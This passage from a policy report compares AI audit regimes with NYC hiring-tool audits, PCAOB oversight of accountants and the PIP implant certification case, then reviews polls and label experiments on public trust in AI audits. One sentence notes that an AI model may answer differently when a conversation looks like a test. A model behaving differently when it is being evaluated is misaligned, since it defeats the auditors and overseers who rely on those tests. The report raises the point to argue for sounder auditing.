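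The ratio depends heavily on missing data. Suppose another 50 applicants did not state their race. If all of them were Black and the tool rejected them all, it would have advanced 26 of 150 Black applicants, and the ratio would be 0.58. This is an extreme case, but readers could not detect it from the published ratio of 0.87.

For tools that score applicants, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This comparison can miss a large difference among the top scorers. If 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, the ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, and 16 of them are men and 4 are women, women are a quarter as likely as men to get an interview.

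### What employers published

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that in late 2023, 155 students acting as job seekers searched the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York, only 14 had posted an audit.

These figures can't show what share of employers broke the law. An employer with no audit might not use such a tool, or might have decided that the law doesn't cover its use of one. The law applies only if the tool's output largely drives the decision, and each employer judges this itself. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider can't tell an employer that breaks the law from one that has no duty to publish. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said that the law did not apply to them.

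Only nine of the 386 published ratios were below 0.8, possibly because employers withheld bad results. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market fall below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had removed a report that contained low ratios. Publishing a low ratio gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue the employer for discrimination, and a lawsuit can cost far more than the city's fine of up to $1,500 a day.

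Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, later collected 116 audits and found that 53 per cent contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This is higher than the earlier rate of nine in 386 partly because that rate counted individual ratios, and each audit reports many. At that rate, an audit with 20 ratios would have more than a one in three chance of containing a low one, if the ratios were independent. The larger collection may also have included worse tools.

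Gerchick and colleagues also found serious faults in the data. In 83 per cent of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was missing. In the audits that disclosed the number missing, 70 per cent of the true ratios could be below 0.8 if the missing applicants might all belong to any one group, and 28 per cent if they resembled the known applicants. Some auditors used invented test data, and in at least one case the applicants' scores came from a random number generator. Random scores are the same on average for every group, so almost any tool would appear fair in such an audit.

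Most of these practices comply with the law. The city separated the roles and defined the measure precisely, but chose one that can miss the bias the law is meant to address. More independent auditors might have been less willing to test a random number generator, but their audits could still have missed that bias.

### The Comptroller's review and its effect on employers

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported on how New York City's consumer agency had enforced the city's AI hiring law. The agency had examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). When the staff phoned the city's helpline with test complaints, 75 per cent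 of the calls never reached the agency. Timko and Schmidt add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the helpline told one caller to complain to the employer.

Of anything in the three schemes, the second review of the 32 companies is the most similar to Gujarat's re-checks, but it mainly tested the city agency. Some of the 17 potential violations do concern the auditors, including their independence and the quality of their data. Nobody has established how many were actual violations, because the agency declined to investigate them all. The agency said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It agreed to adopt ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but refused to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. Timko and Schmidt work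 for DCI, which sells bias audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement.

Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some employers stopped using the tools because of the law, even though the city was not enforcing it. One company told Wright and colleagues that it still used them elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. This helped applicants only if the people who replaced the software are fairer, and human recruiters don't have to publish impact ratios. Wright and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell whether the law has reduced or increased discrimination.

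The law was meant to let candidates avoid employers with biased tools. The students had training and up to half an hour per employer, but they often clicked through 17 or more pages without finding a report. None of the reports they found explained enough to help someone decide whether to apply. Audits probably led few candidates to trust an employer more, though none of these studies surveyed candidates about this.

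## Audit records from company accounts and medical devices

The studies of cloud, platform and hiring audits did not measure trust. Economists have come close to measuring it for US company accounts, because investors stake money on figures that auditors have approved. Two decades of records also show how well those auditors did their work. Europe's system for medical devices has a less encouraging record. A private certifier approved a factory for years while the factory was filling breast implants with industrial silicone.

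### How the US divides the work on company accounts

The Financial Accounting Standards Board, a private non-profit, writes the accounting standards that US public companies must follow. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, has recognised those standards since 1973. Each company hires and pays a private firm to audit its accounts. Four firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) audit companies that make up about 80 per cent of the stock market's value.

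Since 2002 a third body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), has overseen the auditors. It sets auditing standards, inspects firms and brings enforcement cases, as JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB* explains. Fees on public companies and broker-dealers fund the board, and the SEC appoints its members and approves its budget.

An accounting standard defines what a company counts as revenue, while an auditing standard sets how much evidence the auditor must collect before accepting the company's figure. In the Lantern example, the 98 per cent requirement resembles an accounting standard, and a rule on how many test conversations Calder must hold would be an auditing standard. In the US, separate organisations write accounting standards and audit companies, but the PCAOB both writes the auditing standards and inspects audit firms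 against them.

### What failed before 2002

The body that set accounting standards was already separate from the auditors when the energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 and the telecoms company WorldCom followed in July 2002. Arthur Andersen audited both companies. WorldCom had recorded billions of dollars of everyday network costs as investments, which plainly broke the standards. Andersen missed this, but WorldCom's own internal auditors found it.

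Accounting standards were partly to blame for the audit failure at Enron. A company could leave a partnership's debts out of its accounts if outside investors supplied as little as 3 per cent of the partnership's capital. Enron designed partnerships around that threshold, and some failed to meet it. Enron's auditor, Andersen, had a financial reason to be accommodating, since Enron paid it about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work in 2000.

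Before 2002, audit firms inspected each other. *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2015) describes a peer review system that the profession paid for itself and that reviewed even the largest firms only once every three years. Critics thought it lacked independence and was weakly enforced. Deloitte's last review of Andersen gave the firm a clean opinion, which Andersen announced a month after Enron's bankruptcy. In response to the scandals, Congress kept the accounting standard-setter and the private auditors but added a public inspector to oversee the auditors.

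### Whether inspections made accounts more credible

Gipper and colleagues used share prices to test whether the new inspections made investors believe company accounts more. A company's share price usually rises when it reports higher profits than analysts expected and falls when it reports lower ones. Investors who trust the figures should react more strongly to the same surprise. They measured the surprise as the gap between actual yearly earnings per share and the median analyst forecast, and the reaction as the share price's movement, relative to the market, over the three days around the announcement.

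The PCAOB carried out limited inspections of the four largest audit firms in 2003, began full yearly inspections of all large auditors in 2004, and phased in inspections of smaller auditors over three years. For the large auditors, Gipper and colleagues compared 4,289 US companies with 579 US-listed foreign companies whose auditors the PCAOB was not yet inspecting. Both groups faced the same US market and most of the other new rules.

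Before the inspections, a surprise worth 1 per cent of the share price moved the price by about 3.7 per cent. Afterwards it moved the price by about 4.4 per cent, an increase of nearly a fifth relative to the foreign companies. The effect was not statistically clear after the inspectors' first limited visits. It appeared weakly once the PCAOB had published the reports, and became clear after the full inspections.

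The increase does not seem to be just a recovery from Enron or a reaction to other parts of the 2002 law. It was not concentrated among Andersen's former clients, which had the most to prove, and it was even stronger among companies exempt from the law's new audits of internal controls. Reactions also grew among clients of small auditors as inspectors reached each auditor, compared with clients of small auditors not yet inspected.

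The strength of the result depends on how the analysis treats extreme surprises. In some versions that controlled for fixed differences between companies, the effect shrank or was no longer significant, but it returned when the researchers used six years of data instead of four. Gipper had been a research fellow at the PCAOB and Leuz had advised it, though the PCAOB did not fund the study.

This is close to a behavioural measure of trust, in the sense of willingness to rely on something. Unlike people who tell a pollster that they trust auditors, investors who buy shares because of a profit figure lose money if the figure is false. When investors believed the accounts more, shares in companies with disappointing results also fell further, so the study captured belief in the figures rather than a warmer feeling towards companies.

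However, professional traders strongly influence share prices, and many of them follow audit regulation. Lantern's users would be much less likely to notice that someone had begun inspecting Calder. Investors could also have been wrong to believe the accounts more, although Gipper and colleagues cite separate evidence that inspections improved auditors' work on internal controls.

The study supports public oversight of auditors, but it doesn't test the effect of separating auditors from the standard-setter. The same private body wrote the accounting standards before and after 2002, and companies still chose and paid their auditors. The reform also changed who wrote the auditing standards and raised the penalties for bad work, and the study can't separate the effects of these changes from those of the inspections.

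### Two decades of inspections, and a weakened inspector

The PCAOB publishes how often its inspectors find that a firm lacked sufficient evidence for its audit opinion. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives the rates for the six largest firms.

| Audit firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
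| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

In 2023, after two decades of PCAOB inspections, auditors at the four largest firms had too little evidence in about a quarter of the inspected audits. That share is not an error rate for company accounts, because the accounts can be correct even when the auditor has too little evidence, and the PCAOB picks most audits for inspection because they look risky. FedRAMP's assessors and the auditors of online platforms have no comparable published record, so nobody knows whether they do better.

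The sharp fall in 2025 may overstate the improvement in audits. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements* (2026). George Kramer, a lawyer who worked at the PCAOB for 12 years, doubts the results in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026). He calculates that the combined rate for the four largest firms would have been 14 to 17 per cent if earlier trends had continued, but it was 8 per cent. He suspects that the PCAOB or the SEC removed some of the inspectors' findings, but admits that this is speculation. The law keeps draft reports confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the auditors improved or the inspector became more lenient.

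Kramer's suspicion rests partly on recent politics. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, but the Senate removed the provision. The SEC then replaced all but one of the PCAOB's members. The new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, is a retired EY auditor, and EY's results improved the most among the four largest firms. Kramer wants confirmation that former EY staff took no part in decisions about EY.

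The PCAOB's budget for 2026 is $362.1 million, a cut of 9.4 per cent (Ho, 2026, *SEC Approves PCAOB’s 2026 Budget With Major Cuts to Spending*). In November the board approved $350 million for 2027, which still needs the SEC's consent (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). It has also proposed dropping a rule that requires the largest audit firms to have an outside expert evaluate their quality controls (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). It plans to inspect each firm's overall system of quality control instead of looking for faults in individual audits. This could reveal problems that affect many clients at once, but might also end the simple count that lets the public compare firms.

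The "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues proposed for AI could be weakened in the same way if a government could replace its members and cut its budget. The weakening would be easier to spot if the body had to publish its inspectors' draft findings next to the final ones, with secrets removed.

### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, filled breast implants with low-grade industrial silicone instead of medical-grade silicone. Hundreds of thousands of women had received the implants by the time the fraud came to light in 2010 (Bristows, *Case Analysis*, 2017).

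Under European law, an implant manufacturer appointed and paid a notified body, the type of private certifier that the EU's AI Act also uses. It did not need a public agency's approval before sale. PIP chose TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, whose job was to audit PIP's quality management system, examine the design of the implants and keep watch after they went on sale, according to National Law Review's *European Court of Justice to Clarify Device Liability of Notified Bodies*.

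TÜV Rheinland visited PIP's factory eight times between 1997 and 2010. It announced every visit in advance, which gave PIP's staff time to hide the industrial silicone. It never inspected PIP's business records or had an implant tested. Comparing purchases with sales might have shown that PIP was buying too little medical silicone for the number of implants it sold. Calder similarly checked Orrery's release register against the system that serves customers.

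Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, had her implants removed. PIP was insolvent, so she sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that unannounced audits, product tests and a proper review of the business records would have exposed the fraud. When Germany's highest civil court asked what the law had required, the European Court of Justice (2017) answered that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or review business records, but had to act if it had evidence that a device might not comply.

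The court also held that notified bodies exist to protect the people who use the devices, but it left national courts to decide whether those people could claim damages from a certifier (Palmer and Campbell, 2017, *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*). In 2013 a court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland liable to French victims whether or not PIP had deceived it, while German courts rejected similar claims (National Law Review, *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*). Schmitt lost her case in June 2017. In 2021 an appeal court in Paris found that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

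The requirements for implants were public law, and the certifier was a separate organisation, yet certification did not stop the fraud. The main gap was in the rules for checking compliance. TÜV Rheinland announced its visits in advance and reviewed documents. These methods could reveal carelessness, but they relied largely on the manufacturer's honesty, just as audits at the two lower AI Assurance Levels rely largely on the AI provider's.

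The case doesn't prove that the fee from PIP was to blame, because a government inspector with the same few duties could have been fooled too. But a certifier that depends on a manufacturer for business has little reason to do expensive checks that the law doesn't require.

The EU tightened the rules in 2013 and again in a regulation that has applied since May 2021:

- The notified body must visit without warning at least once every five years and test a sample of the devices.
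- A lead auditor should not normally audit the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row.
- A manufacturer may not apply to two notified bodies at once for the same assessment, and must disclose earlier refusals.
- Experts from the European Commission and other member states help national authorities to assess the notified bodies.

The rule on applications makes it harder for a manufacturer to search for a certifier that will approve its device, but the manufacturer still chooses and pays the certifier. Five years is also a long time between surprise visits. If the visits came exactly five years apart, a fraud that began at a random moment would continue for two and a half years on average before the next one. Orrery would change Lantern's model about 22 times in that time.

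### When a public body should do the checking itself

PIP's implants raise the question of whether some checks are too important to leave to a firm that the provider pays. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) examines auditing in nine high-risk areas, mostly in the US, including aircraft safety, cybersecurity at nuclear plants, medical software, radio devices and company accounts. For each area, it records who develops the audit method, who collects the evidence, who judges it and who oversees the auditors.

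Public bodies tended to do more of the work where an audit was "critical". How critical it was depended on the possible harm to outsiders, the uncertainty of the risk, the cost of verifying a company's claims and the sensitivity of the information. They were also more involved in industries with only a few large companies. In aviation, public bodies were heavily involved in developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it. For radio devices, private firms collected and judged the evidence, and public bodies oversaw them.

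Stein and colleagues turn this pattern into a test with three steps:

1. Decide how critical the audit is. If it is critical, a public body or an auditor that the public body appoints should do it. An auditor chosen by the company is acceptable only when the risks are well understood and the tests are standardised.
2. Find out who has, or could efficiently build, the staff, skills and access. A large number of audits favours private firms, as long as they don't need sensitive information.
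3. Choose the type of auditor whose independence and resources fit those needs.

For AI, they conclude that public bodies should take a direct part in testing for critical risks when the tests require deep access to a model or sensitive information. Private firms under public oversight could do most audits of governance and security, as well as tests through the ordinary user interface. The table shows how this reasoning applies to Orrery.

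| Check on Orrery | What makes it more or less critical | Who should do it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether staff followed the release procedure | Familiar kind of audit; mostly documents and interviews | Private auditor under public oversight |
| Whether Lantern gives the crisis line | Serious harm to users, but ordinary access is enough | Private auditor, once the test is standardised |
| Whether outsiders can steal the model weights | Established skills, but very sensitive findings | Private auditor under public oversight, though the case is close |
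| Whether the model can help make a pathogen with its safeguards off | Possible mass harm, uncertain risk, deep access | Public body, or an auditor it appoints |

The paper is inconsistent about security audits. It assigns them to private firms because the methods are relatively mature, but elsewhere says the methods are unstandardised and the information is sensitive for national security. A government following the paper's own first step could reasonably keep the most sensitive security tests for itself.

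To audit AI companies, a public body would need far more staff than most now have. Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction such as the US or the EU might need hundreds. FedRAMP, by comparison, has about two dozen. But only a few companies build the most advanced models, so the number of critical audits might be manageable.

The most serious objection is that the test is based on what governments do, and governments may have chosen badly. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how well any of the nine systems works. Aviation's system is among the most public, yet US regulators let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, two of which crashed, killing 346 people. Some of the measurements are also crude. For example, they estimate the uncertainty of a risk partly from the length of the relevant ISO standards.

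In some of the most dangerous industries, including aviation and nuclear security, governments both help write the test and judge the results. They rely more on public control than on separating those jobs. A government that wanted strict separation for the most dangerous AI tests would be departing from this practice and would need a reason other than precedent.

### Where AI differs from accounts and implants

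Inaccurate company accounts often come to light when the company runs out of money, and investigators can then work out what the auditor missed. AI auditors may not get this feedback, because a model that could help make a pathogen might cause no harm for years. An attack could be the first evidence that the auditor was wrong to pass it.

An inspector can also take an implant off a shelf and analyse the silicone, which has the same composition whether or not anyone tests it. An AI model may answer differently when a conversation looks like a test, so an inspector would learn less from a surprise visit to Orrery than from one to PIP. The equivalent check for an AI model would be to sample real conversations without warning.

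The share-price study would also be hard to repeat for AI. Researchers could test whether hospitals' orders for chat services respond more strongly to published safety results once a public body starts inspecting the auditors. But Gipper and colleagues studied thousands of companies, and Illinois's audit law will cover only a handful of developers. With so few, even a one-fifth increase in customers' reactions would be hard to distinguish from the effects of a new model or a price cut.

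## Surveys: whom people want to write the rules and run the tests

Pollsters have asked people directly whom they want in charge of AI, because there is no measure of chat users' trust comparable to the share prices from which economists could infer investors' trust. Independent experts tend to come first when a poll lists them, but most polls ask about oversight in general and don't separate writing the rules from running the tests.

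### Gallup's two questions

In 2025 Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US think tank, asked a nationally representative sample of American adults about the two jobs separately. One question was who should create rules for companies developing AI, and the other was who should test AI systems for safety before release. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, report these answers:

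| | Should create the rules | Should run the tests |
|---|---|---|
| US government | 54% | 48% |
| Companies together | 53% | No figure |
| Each company for itself | 16% | 37% |
| Independent experts | No figure | 72% |

The columns add up to 123 and 157 per cent, so people could give more than one answer. At least 26 per cent must have wanted the government to write rules and experts to run tests, because 54 and 72 add up to 126. But some of them may have wanted the government to run tests too, so the published totals can't show how many Americans want the two jobs kept apart. The share who wanted the government to write the rules and experts to run the tests without it could be anywhere from zero to 52 per cent.

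Independent experts also appear only in the answers on testing. People may have chosen them because they think the tester should be separate from the rule-writer, or because they would like experts to do every job. Other polls make the second explanation plausible. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for strict limits on AI, asked US adults who should determine how advanced AI develops. International and independent scientific organisations took two of the top three places, national regulators took the other, and AI companies came fourth.

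The clearest result in the Gallup survey is that few people want each company to write its own rules. Illinois, California and the EU's code of practice all leave much of that job to the developer. More than twice as many people would let a company run its own tests, although the gap might have been smaller if the question about rules had not also offered the option of companies writing them together.

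The latest edition, Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026), is based on a web survey of 3,152 adults in June 2026. Its summary covers AI use, trust and training but gives no new figures on who should write rules or run tests. The 2025 answers to those questions predate the Hugging Face attack and the White House accord.

### Support for one body that does both jobs

Many people accept a public body that both writes the rules and checks compliance, at least when the alternative is for companies to check themselves. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) reports a survey of 1,007 likely US voters on 10 and 11 June 2026. In it, 62 per cent preferred that the federal government set safety standards and evaluate whether companies meet them, 24 per cent preferred that companies do both, and 14 per cent were not sure. No option combined a government standard with a private auditor,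 so respondents who wanted that had to pick the nearer option or "not sure".

British polls ask about an "independent regulator", which usually both writes the rules and checks that companies follow them. The Financial Conduct Authority, for example, writes detailed rules for British financial firms and supervises them. Someone who wants a similar body for AI wants it to be independent of the companies, and perhaps of ministers, but hasn't asked for a separate auditor.

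The best British sample comes from a survey for the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, reported in NatCen's *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* In October and November 2024, 3,513 UK adults from a randomly recruited panel answered, and 58 per cent said an independent regulator should ensure that AI is used safely. Adults under 45 were more likely to choose companies, while those aged 55 and over were more likely to choose the government or an independent regulator. An independent regulator was already the most common answer, at 41 per cent, in the two institutes' *How do people feel about AI?* (2023).

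The Ada Lovelace Institute polled another 1,928 UK adults in late 2025. *Great (public) expectations* (Parker, 2025) reports that 82 per cent supported mandatory safety testing and 89 per cent thought it important that AI is "regulated independently", while only 1 per cent thought this not at all important. Many also had reason to want independence from the government, since 84 per cent were concerned that it would put the technology sector's needs ahead of the public's.

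### Polls that found no clear favourite

Agreement is much weaker when people have to choose one organisation from a long list. Just Capital, a US non-profit that studies how companies behave, surveyed 1,000 adults online on 18 August 2026. Just Capital's *Americans Are Worried About AI Safety* reports no consensus on who should monitor AI safety:

- 23 per cent chose a federal agency like the Food and Drug Administration.
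- 18 per cent chose a coalition of AI industry leaders.
- 13 per cent chose an international board of industry experts.
- 11 per cent chose an association of industry leaders overseen by Congress.
- 20 per cent were not sure.

Just Capital attributes the 23 per cent figure to daily AI users, but it probably applies to all adults, because the 18 per cent figure listed with it appears elsewhere as the overall figure. Among daily users, 29 per cent chose the industry coalition. None of these options matches an auditor like Calder, and three of the four involve people from the industry. The sample was not random, so Just Capital could not calculate a margin of error.

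RAND, a US research organisation, surveyed 2,000 US adults in March and April 2025 and found strong support for oversight but little agreement on whom to trust with advanced AI (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026, *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*). The survey first asked how important it was that "a responsible entity" monitor and oversee the most capable AI systems. On a ten-point scale, 78 per cent gave a score of 6 or more, and 48 per cent gave a 10. It then asked "who would you trust most to manage and operate them?" and allowed one answer.

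The most common answer was "none of the above". Sargent and colleagues interpret it as having no opinion, because the list had no "not sure" option, but someone who distrusted every organisation on the list would also have chosen it. Among people who chose a specific arrangement, more than half picked a multinational partnership or a public-private one. Each extra point on the scale for how important people considered monitoring was associated with about 23 per cent higher odds of choosing the multinational partnership over "none of the above".

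This result doesn't contradict Gallup's, because managing and operating an AI system is a different job from testing it. A person could trust a private firm to run a chat service and still want an outsider to inspect it, but respondents couldn't say so in answering RAND's question.

### What people in focus groups wanted from a certificate

Polls rarely ask people for their reasons. *Public Attitudes Towards AI Assurance* (2024) reports on 12 online focus groups that the agency Thinks Insight & Strategy held for the British government. The 35 participants each attended two sessions, one week apart, on "AI assurance", the government's term for checking AI systems and communicating whether they are trustworthy. The report says that participants hardly ever assess a product's safety themselves. They rely on the brand, what friends use, how professional a website looks, or a mark of approval.

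Participants liked certification because it saved them effort. They compared it with the FCA's mark on financial products and the British Lion mark on eggs. Most said they would trust an AI product if they knew it was certified, without needing further detail. One participant said they would not use a website without a padlock symbol. But the padlock meant only that the connection was encrypted, and a fraudulent shop could have one. AI certificates could create the same expectations gap as financial audits, where the public assumes the check covers more than it does.

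Participants cared more about who issued the certificate than how the process worked. They wanted an issuer with technical expertise and no financial stake in AI. They did not trust developers to judge their own products, and disliked the phrase "certified AI company" because they assumed it meant the developer had done the checking. Some saw a clear role for the government, but others doubted its competence.

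Professional terms confused many participants. "Safety testing" and "risk assessment" were reassuring, but "conformity assessment" and "compliance audit" sounded like jargon. Participants could not tell whether a "trusted third party" was an independent body or a business. One responded to "conformity assessment" by asking, "What is it conforming to?" A public standard answers that question, but the groups did not discuss who should write one.

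Many of the less digitally confident participants said they would not trust a self-driving car even if it were certified, and some people wanted to see others use such cars safely first. By contrast, people already unlocked their phones with facial recognition without knowing whether anyone had checked it. Participants also worried about job losses, loneliness and the deliberate spread of false information, which an audit of a product's safety does not address. Some objected to AI in classrooms or doctors' surgeries, however well it worked.

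With only 35 participants, the study can't show how common these views are in Britain. The groups also spent three hours on a subject most people never discuss, and participants asked for more detail about testing as the discussion went on. Thinks Insight & Strategy cautions that participants already used products such as Alexa without that detail.

### How wording changes the answers

The highest support for outside review comes from Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), which asked 1,690 US adults on 18 and 19 June whether they supported having "independent, third-party evaluators" review the most powerful AI systems before deployment. Overall, 89 per cent were in favour, including 91 per cent of Democrats and 87 per cent of Republicans. The question mentioned no drawbacks, and the only answers listed were degrees of support and opposition, with no option to abstain.

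Support for government testing of models was lower among AIPI's voters, at 59 per cent. AIPI presented arguments on both sides and let people answer "not sure", so the 30-point gap does not measure how much more people like independent reviewers than official ones. In the same survey, 71 per cent backed a bill that would require companies to conduct safety tests before release, again after seeing arguments on both sides. So people will also support testing by the company itself when a question doesn't mention an outsider.

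The word "independent" makes a survey option more appealing, since hardly anyone would ask for a biased reviewer. People who support "independent" review may not be picturing a private auditor that the AI company chooses and pays, so pollsters could learn more by describing a realistic arrangement like that one. Fathom's *AI Governance* reports a spring 2026 poll in which 86 per cent called trust and verification important, even when warned that verification could slow innovation. That suggests people were not just agreeing out of politeness, but it does not test whether they would accept an auditor paid by the company.

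Measures of trust vary even more, with companies coming second in one poll and last in another. In Fathom's poll, 71 per cent trusted independent experts to govern AI, 61 per cent trusted technology companies and 51 per cent trusted federal agencies. A YouGov survey published by Anthropic (2026) asked 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025 whom they trusted to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. Experts again came first, but with only 43 per cent, while the federal government got 20 per cent and AI companies 15 per cent.

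Opinion is unlikely to have changed that much in a few months, so the gap probably comes from the wording and the choice of answers. The experts' lead is more credible because it appears in both polls, although Fathom campaigns for giving independent experts this role. Trusting experts doesn't make an independent body people's first demand, however. In Anthropic's survey, 29 per cent put "independent watchdogs with real power" among their top three ways to make AI serve humanity, compared with 47 per cent for making companies legally liable for harm.

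Answers about "the government" also depend on who holds office. AP-NORC (2026) found that the share of Republicans with at least moderate trust in information from federal agencies rose from 26 per cent in 2024 to 49 per cent in 2026, while the share of Democrats fell from 72 to 41 per cent. Public trust in a federal standard for chat services could rise or fall after an election even if the standard stayed the same.

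Survey results can also change when others report them. CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation* presented the Ada Lovelace Institute's 89 per cent as support for an independent regulator "equipped with enforcement powers", which is more specific than independent regulation of AI. ITI (2025), an association of translators and interpreters, described the 58 per cent from the 2024 survey as people who wanted a regulator and AI companies to share responsibility, but NatCen's summary mentions only the regulator.

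### People without a view

Many people want more oversight but are not sure who should provide it. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,320 US adults in June and July 2026. It found that 68 per cent thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, and 1 per cent were not sure. But when Annenberg asked a nearly identical panel in February and March whether the federal government or the states should take the lead, 33 per cent were not sure.

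The table shows how the share without a view varies with the question.

| Survey | What the question asked | Most common view | No view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight | Should independent evaluators review powerful systems? | Yes, 89% | No such option listed |
| AIPI | Who should set standards and check them? | Federal government, 62% | 14% |
| Just Capital | Who should monitor AI safety? | Agency like the FDA, 23% | 20% |
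| Annenberg | Which level of government should lead? | Federal, 52% | 33% |
| Verasight | Who should have the final say in safety disputes? | Government, 49% | 35% |
| Verasight | Whom do you trust more to judge whether a model is safe? | US government, 30% | 56% |

The last question offered only the government and Anthropic, and 56 per cent said they weren't familiar enough with the situation. In the same sample, 89 per cent supported independent review. Many of those supporters probably want someone to check AI without having a particular scheme in mind, and a news story or political campaign could persuade them to support quite different schemes.

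### Preferring an arrangement and trusting its results

A person can prefer an arrangement without trusting the organisation that runs it. In AIPI's survey, 67 per cent of Democrats wanted the federal government to set and check AI standards, but AP-NORC found that only 41 per cent of Democrats had even moderate trust in information from federal agencies. The surveys used different samples and questions, but the same person could hold both views. Someone may want the government to check Lantern because the alternative is for Orrery to check it, and still doubt the result.

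Some polls ask people to predict their own reactions. Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025) reports that 72 per cent of UK adults expected laws and regulation to make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62 per cent in the earlier survey. Just Capital found that 55 per cent of Americans thought a slowdown in AI development would increase their trust in AI models. These answers show what people believe would reassure them, but people who rely on brands and habit may not notice a new law, and may have forgotten their answer by the time they see a certificate.

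In Gallup's 2025 survey, 31 per cent of US adults trusted AI at least somewhat to make fair and unbiased decisions, and Gallup describes trust in 2026 as still low and largely unchanged. METR and others published several outside reviews of AI developers between the two surveys. Most of the people Gallup surveyed had probably never heard of these reviews, so the lack of change doesn't prove that such reviews fail to build trust.

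## Experiments: does an audit or certificate raise trust in AI?

Researchers can test whether a certificate raises trust instead of asking people to predict whether it would. They show a certificate to some randomly chosen participants but not to others, then compare how much the two groups trust the same AI system. Several teams have done this since 2023, with conflicting results. Most used invented systems and questionnaires, so they measured first impressions rather than the habits of someone who has used a chat service for a year.

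### Labels that raised trust

In an early study, *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Scharowski and colleagues interviewed 12 people and surveyed a census-representative sample of 302 others. A label raised trust and willingness to use AI for both low-stakes purposes, such as recommending music, and high-stakes ones, such as screening job applicants, and the effect was larger when the stakes were high. The interviews suggested that a label can ease worries about privacy but does less to ease worries about how well the AI works, which matters most to a Lantern user in distress.

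The most detailed evidence in favour of labels comes from three experiments by de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*. In the first, 128 people imagined applying for a job at a company that used an AI system called MyJob to decide whom to interview. Half of them saw a "trustworthy AI" label with a short explanation. Participants then rated MyJob's competence, its goodwill towards them and their own intention to use such systems, all on scales from 1 to 7.

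The second experiment, with 232 people, added a more detailed label. It listed the seven requirements for trustworthy AI proposed by an expert group that the European Commission had set up. The third used the detailed label with 846 people, nearly all in the UK, recruited to match the population by age, gender and ethnicity. The table shows how much each label changed the average rating.

| Experiment | System that participants rated | Competence | Goodwill | Intention to use |
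|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, 128 people | With plain label | +0.95 | +0.84 | +1.10 |
| Second, 232 people | With plain label | +2.06 | +1.53 | +2.21 |
| Second, 232 people | With detailed label | +2.63 | +1.97 | +2.46 |
| Third, 846 people | With detailed label | +0.79 | +0.94 | +0.64 |
| Third, 846 people | Without a label, after a labelled one | −0.30 | −0.13 (may be chance) | −0.29 |

The third experiment deserves the most weight because it used a broader sample. The researchers recruited participants for the first two through social media and direct messages, and most were young and well educated. Some may have known the researchers or guessed what they hoped to find. In the third experiment, the detailed label's effect on trust in competence fell from 2.63 points to 0.79.

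An effect of 0.79 is still large. It means that a typical person who saw the label trusted the system's competence more than about three-quarters of the people who didn't. However, the comparison group read that the system had not received a certification label, right after learning that some systems have one. In a real market, most uncertified services would not mention certification, and people might hold the missing label against them less.

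The last row of the table shows that a label can harm other companies. People who had just rated a labelled system trusted the next, unlabelled system less than people who had seen no labels did. If a small rival of Lantern gave the crisis line just as reliably but could not afford an audit, some users would trust it less once Lantern carried a label, although nothing about the rival had changed.

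The label also helped a music recommender about as much as the AI recruiter, which conflicts with Scharowski and colleagues' finding that stakes matter. De Almeida and colleagues suggest that people treat a label as a general symbol of credibility and assume that the certifier has already considered the risks. If so, a company could benefit about as much from a superficial check as from a thorough one, at least until something went wrong.

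### Certificates that made little difference

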